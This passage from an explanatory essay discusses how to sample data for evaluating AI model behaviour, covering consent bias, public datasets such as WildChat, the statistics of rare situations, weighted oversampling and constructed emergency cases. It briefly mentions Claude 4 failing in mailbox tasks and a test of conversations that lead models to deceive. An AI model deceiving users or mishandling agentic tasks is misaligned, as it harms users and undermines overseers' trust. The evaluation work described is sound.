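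Asking for consent also makes the sample selective. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI planned an early testing phase for users who opt in. That respects people's choices, but enthusiasts who volunteer for unfinished software may differ from ordinary users, much as trial volunteers differ from ordinary patients. Mailboxes, the setting in which Claude 4 failed, are among the hardest to sample from real life because they also hold messages from people who never consented.

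Public data can fill part of the gap. OpenAI explains that WildChat contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, with users who agreed to publication in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. When Williams and colleagues based their simulation on WildChat, its forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat simulation picked the better of two models 64 per cent of the time. Outside auditors can therefore make rough forecasts about chat, but the researchers did not test whether public data would work for agents.

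### Rare, severe and future situations

Suppose a situation occurs once in 100,000 uses. The chance that it appears at least once in a proportional sample of 10,000 is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000 = 9.5 per cent.

If a situation arises in 1 in 100,000 requests, a sample needs about 300,000 examples, most of them routine, to have a 95 per cent chance of including it, and even then it might appear only once. Yet if each of 500 million users sent one request a week, the situation would arise 5,000 times a week. OpenAI says its own simulation can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

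When records of use exist, it helps to sample more heavily where a rare situation is likely to appear. Suppose the situation arises in 1 in 100,000 cases, and a filter flags 1 per cent of traffic, including every instance of it. The situation then makes up 1 in 1,000 of the flagged cases, so a sample of 10,000 of them would contain about ten instances. Weighting the results to correct for the oversampling gives an unbiased estimate for all use. Williams and colleagues propose this kind of sampling for future versions of their method. OpenAI already has a test made of real conversations chosen because they reliably lead models to deceive, but such a test can't provide an overall rate without the weights.

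Developers should not wait for examples of severe harms, even if they would eventually arrive, because that would mean letting a model mishandle a real suicide threat or power cut in order to collect data on it. Logs also contain no examples of situations that have not yet arisen, such as mailbox tasks before a company first gives its model a mailbox. Williams and colleagues accordingly caution that their results do not show the method would still work after a sudden expansion of what models can do.

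Developers have to construct these cases deliberately, with simulated tools and invented people, just as an explanatory trial creates conditions that are rare in ordinary care. The constructed cases can take up only a small part of the dataset. Reserving 500 of the 10,000 training examples for constructed emergencies would leave 4,750 plain chats, 2,850 chats with tools and 1,900 autonomous tasks. In testing, developers need to report results for constructed cases separately. If one kind of emergency makes up 1 in 100,000 uses, a model that fails half of those emergencies adds only 0.0005 percentage points to its overall rate of misbehaviour.
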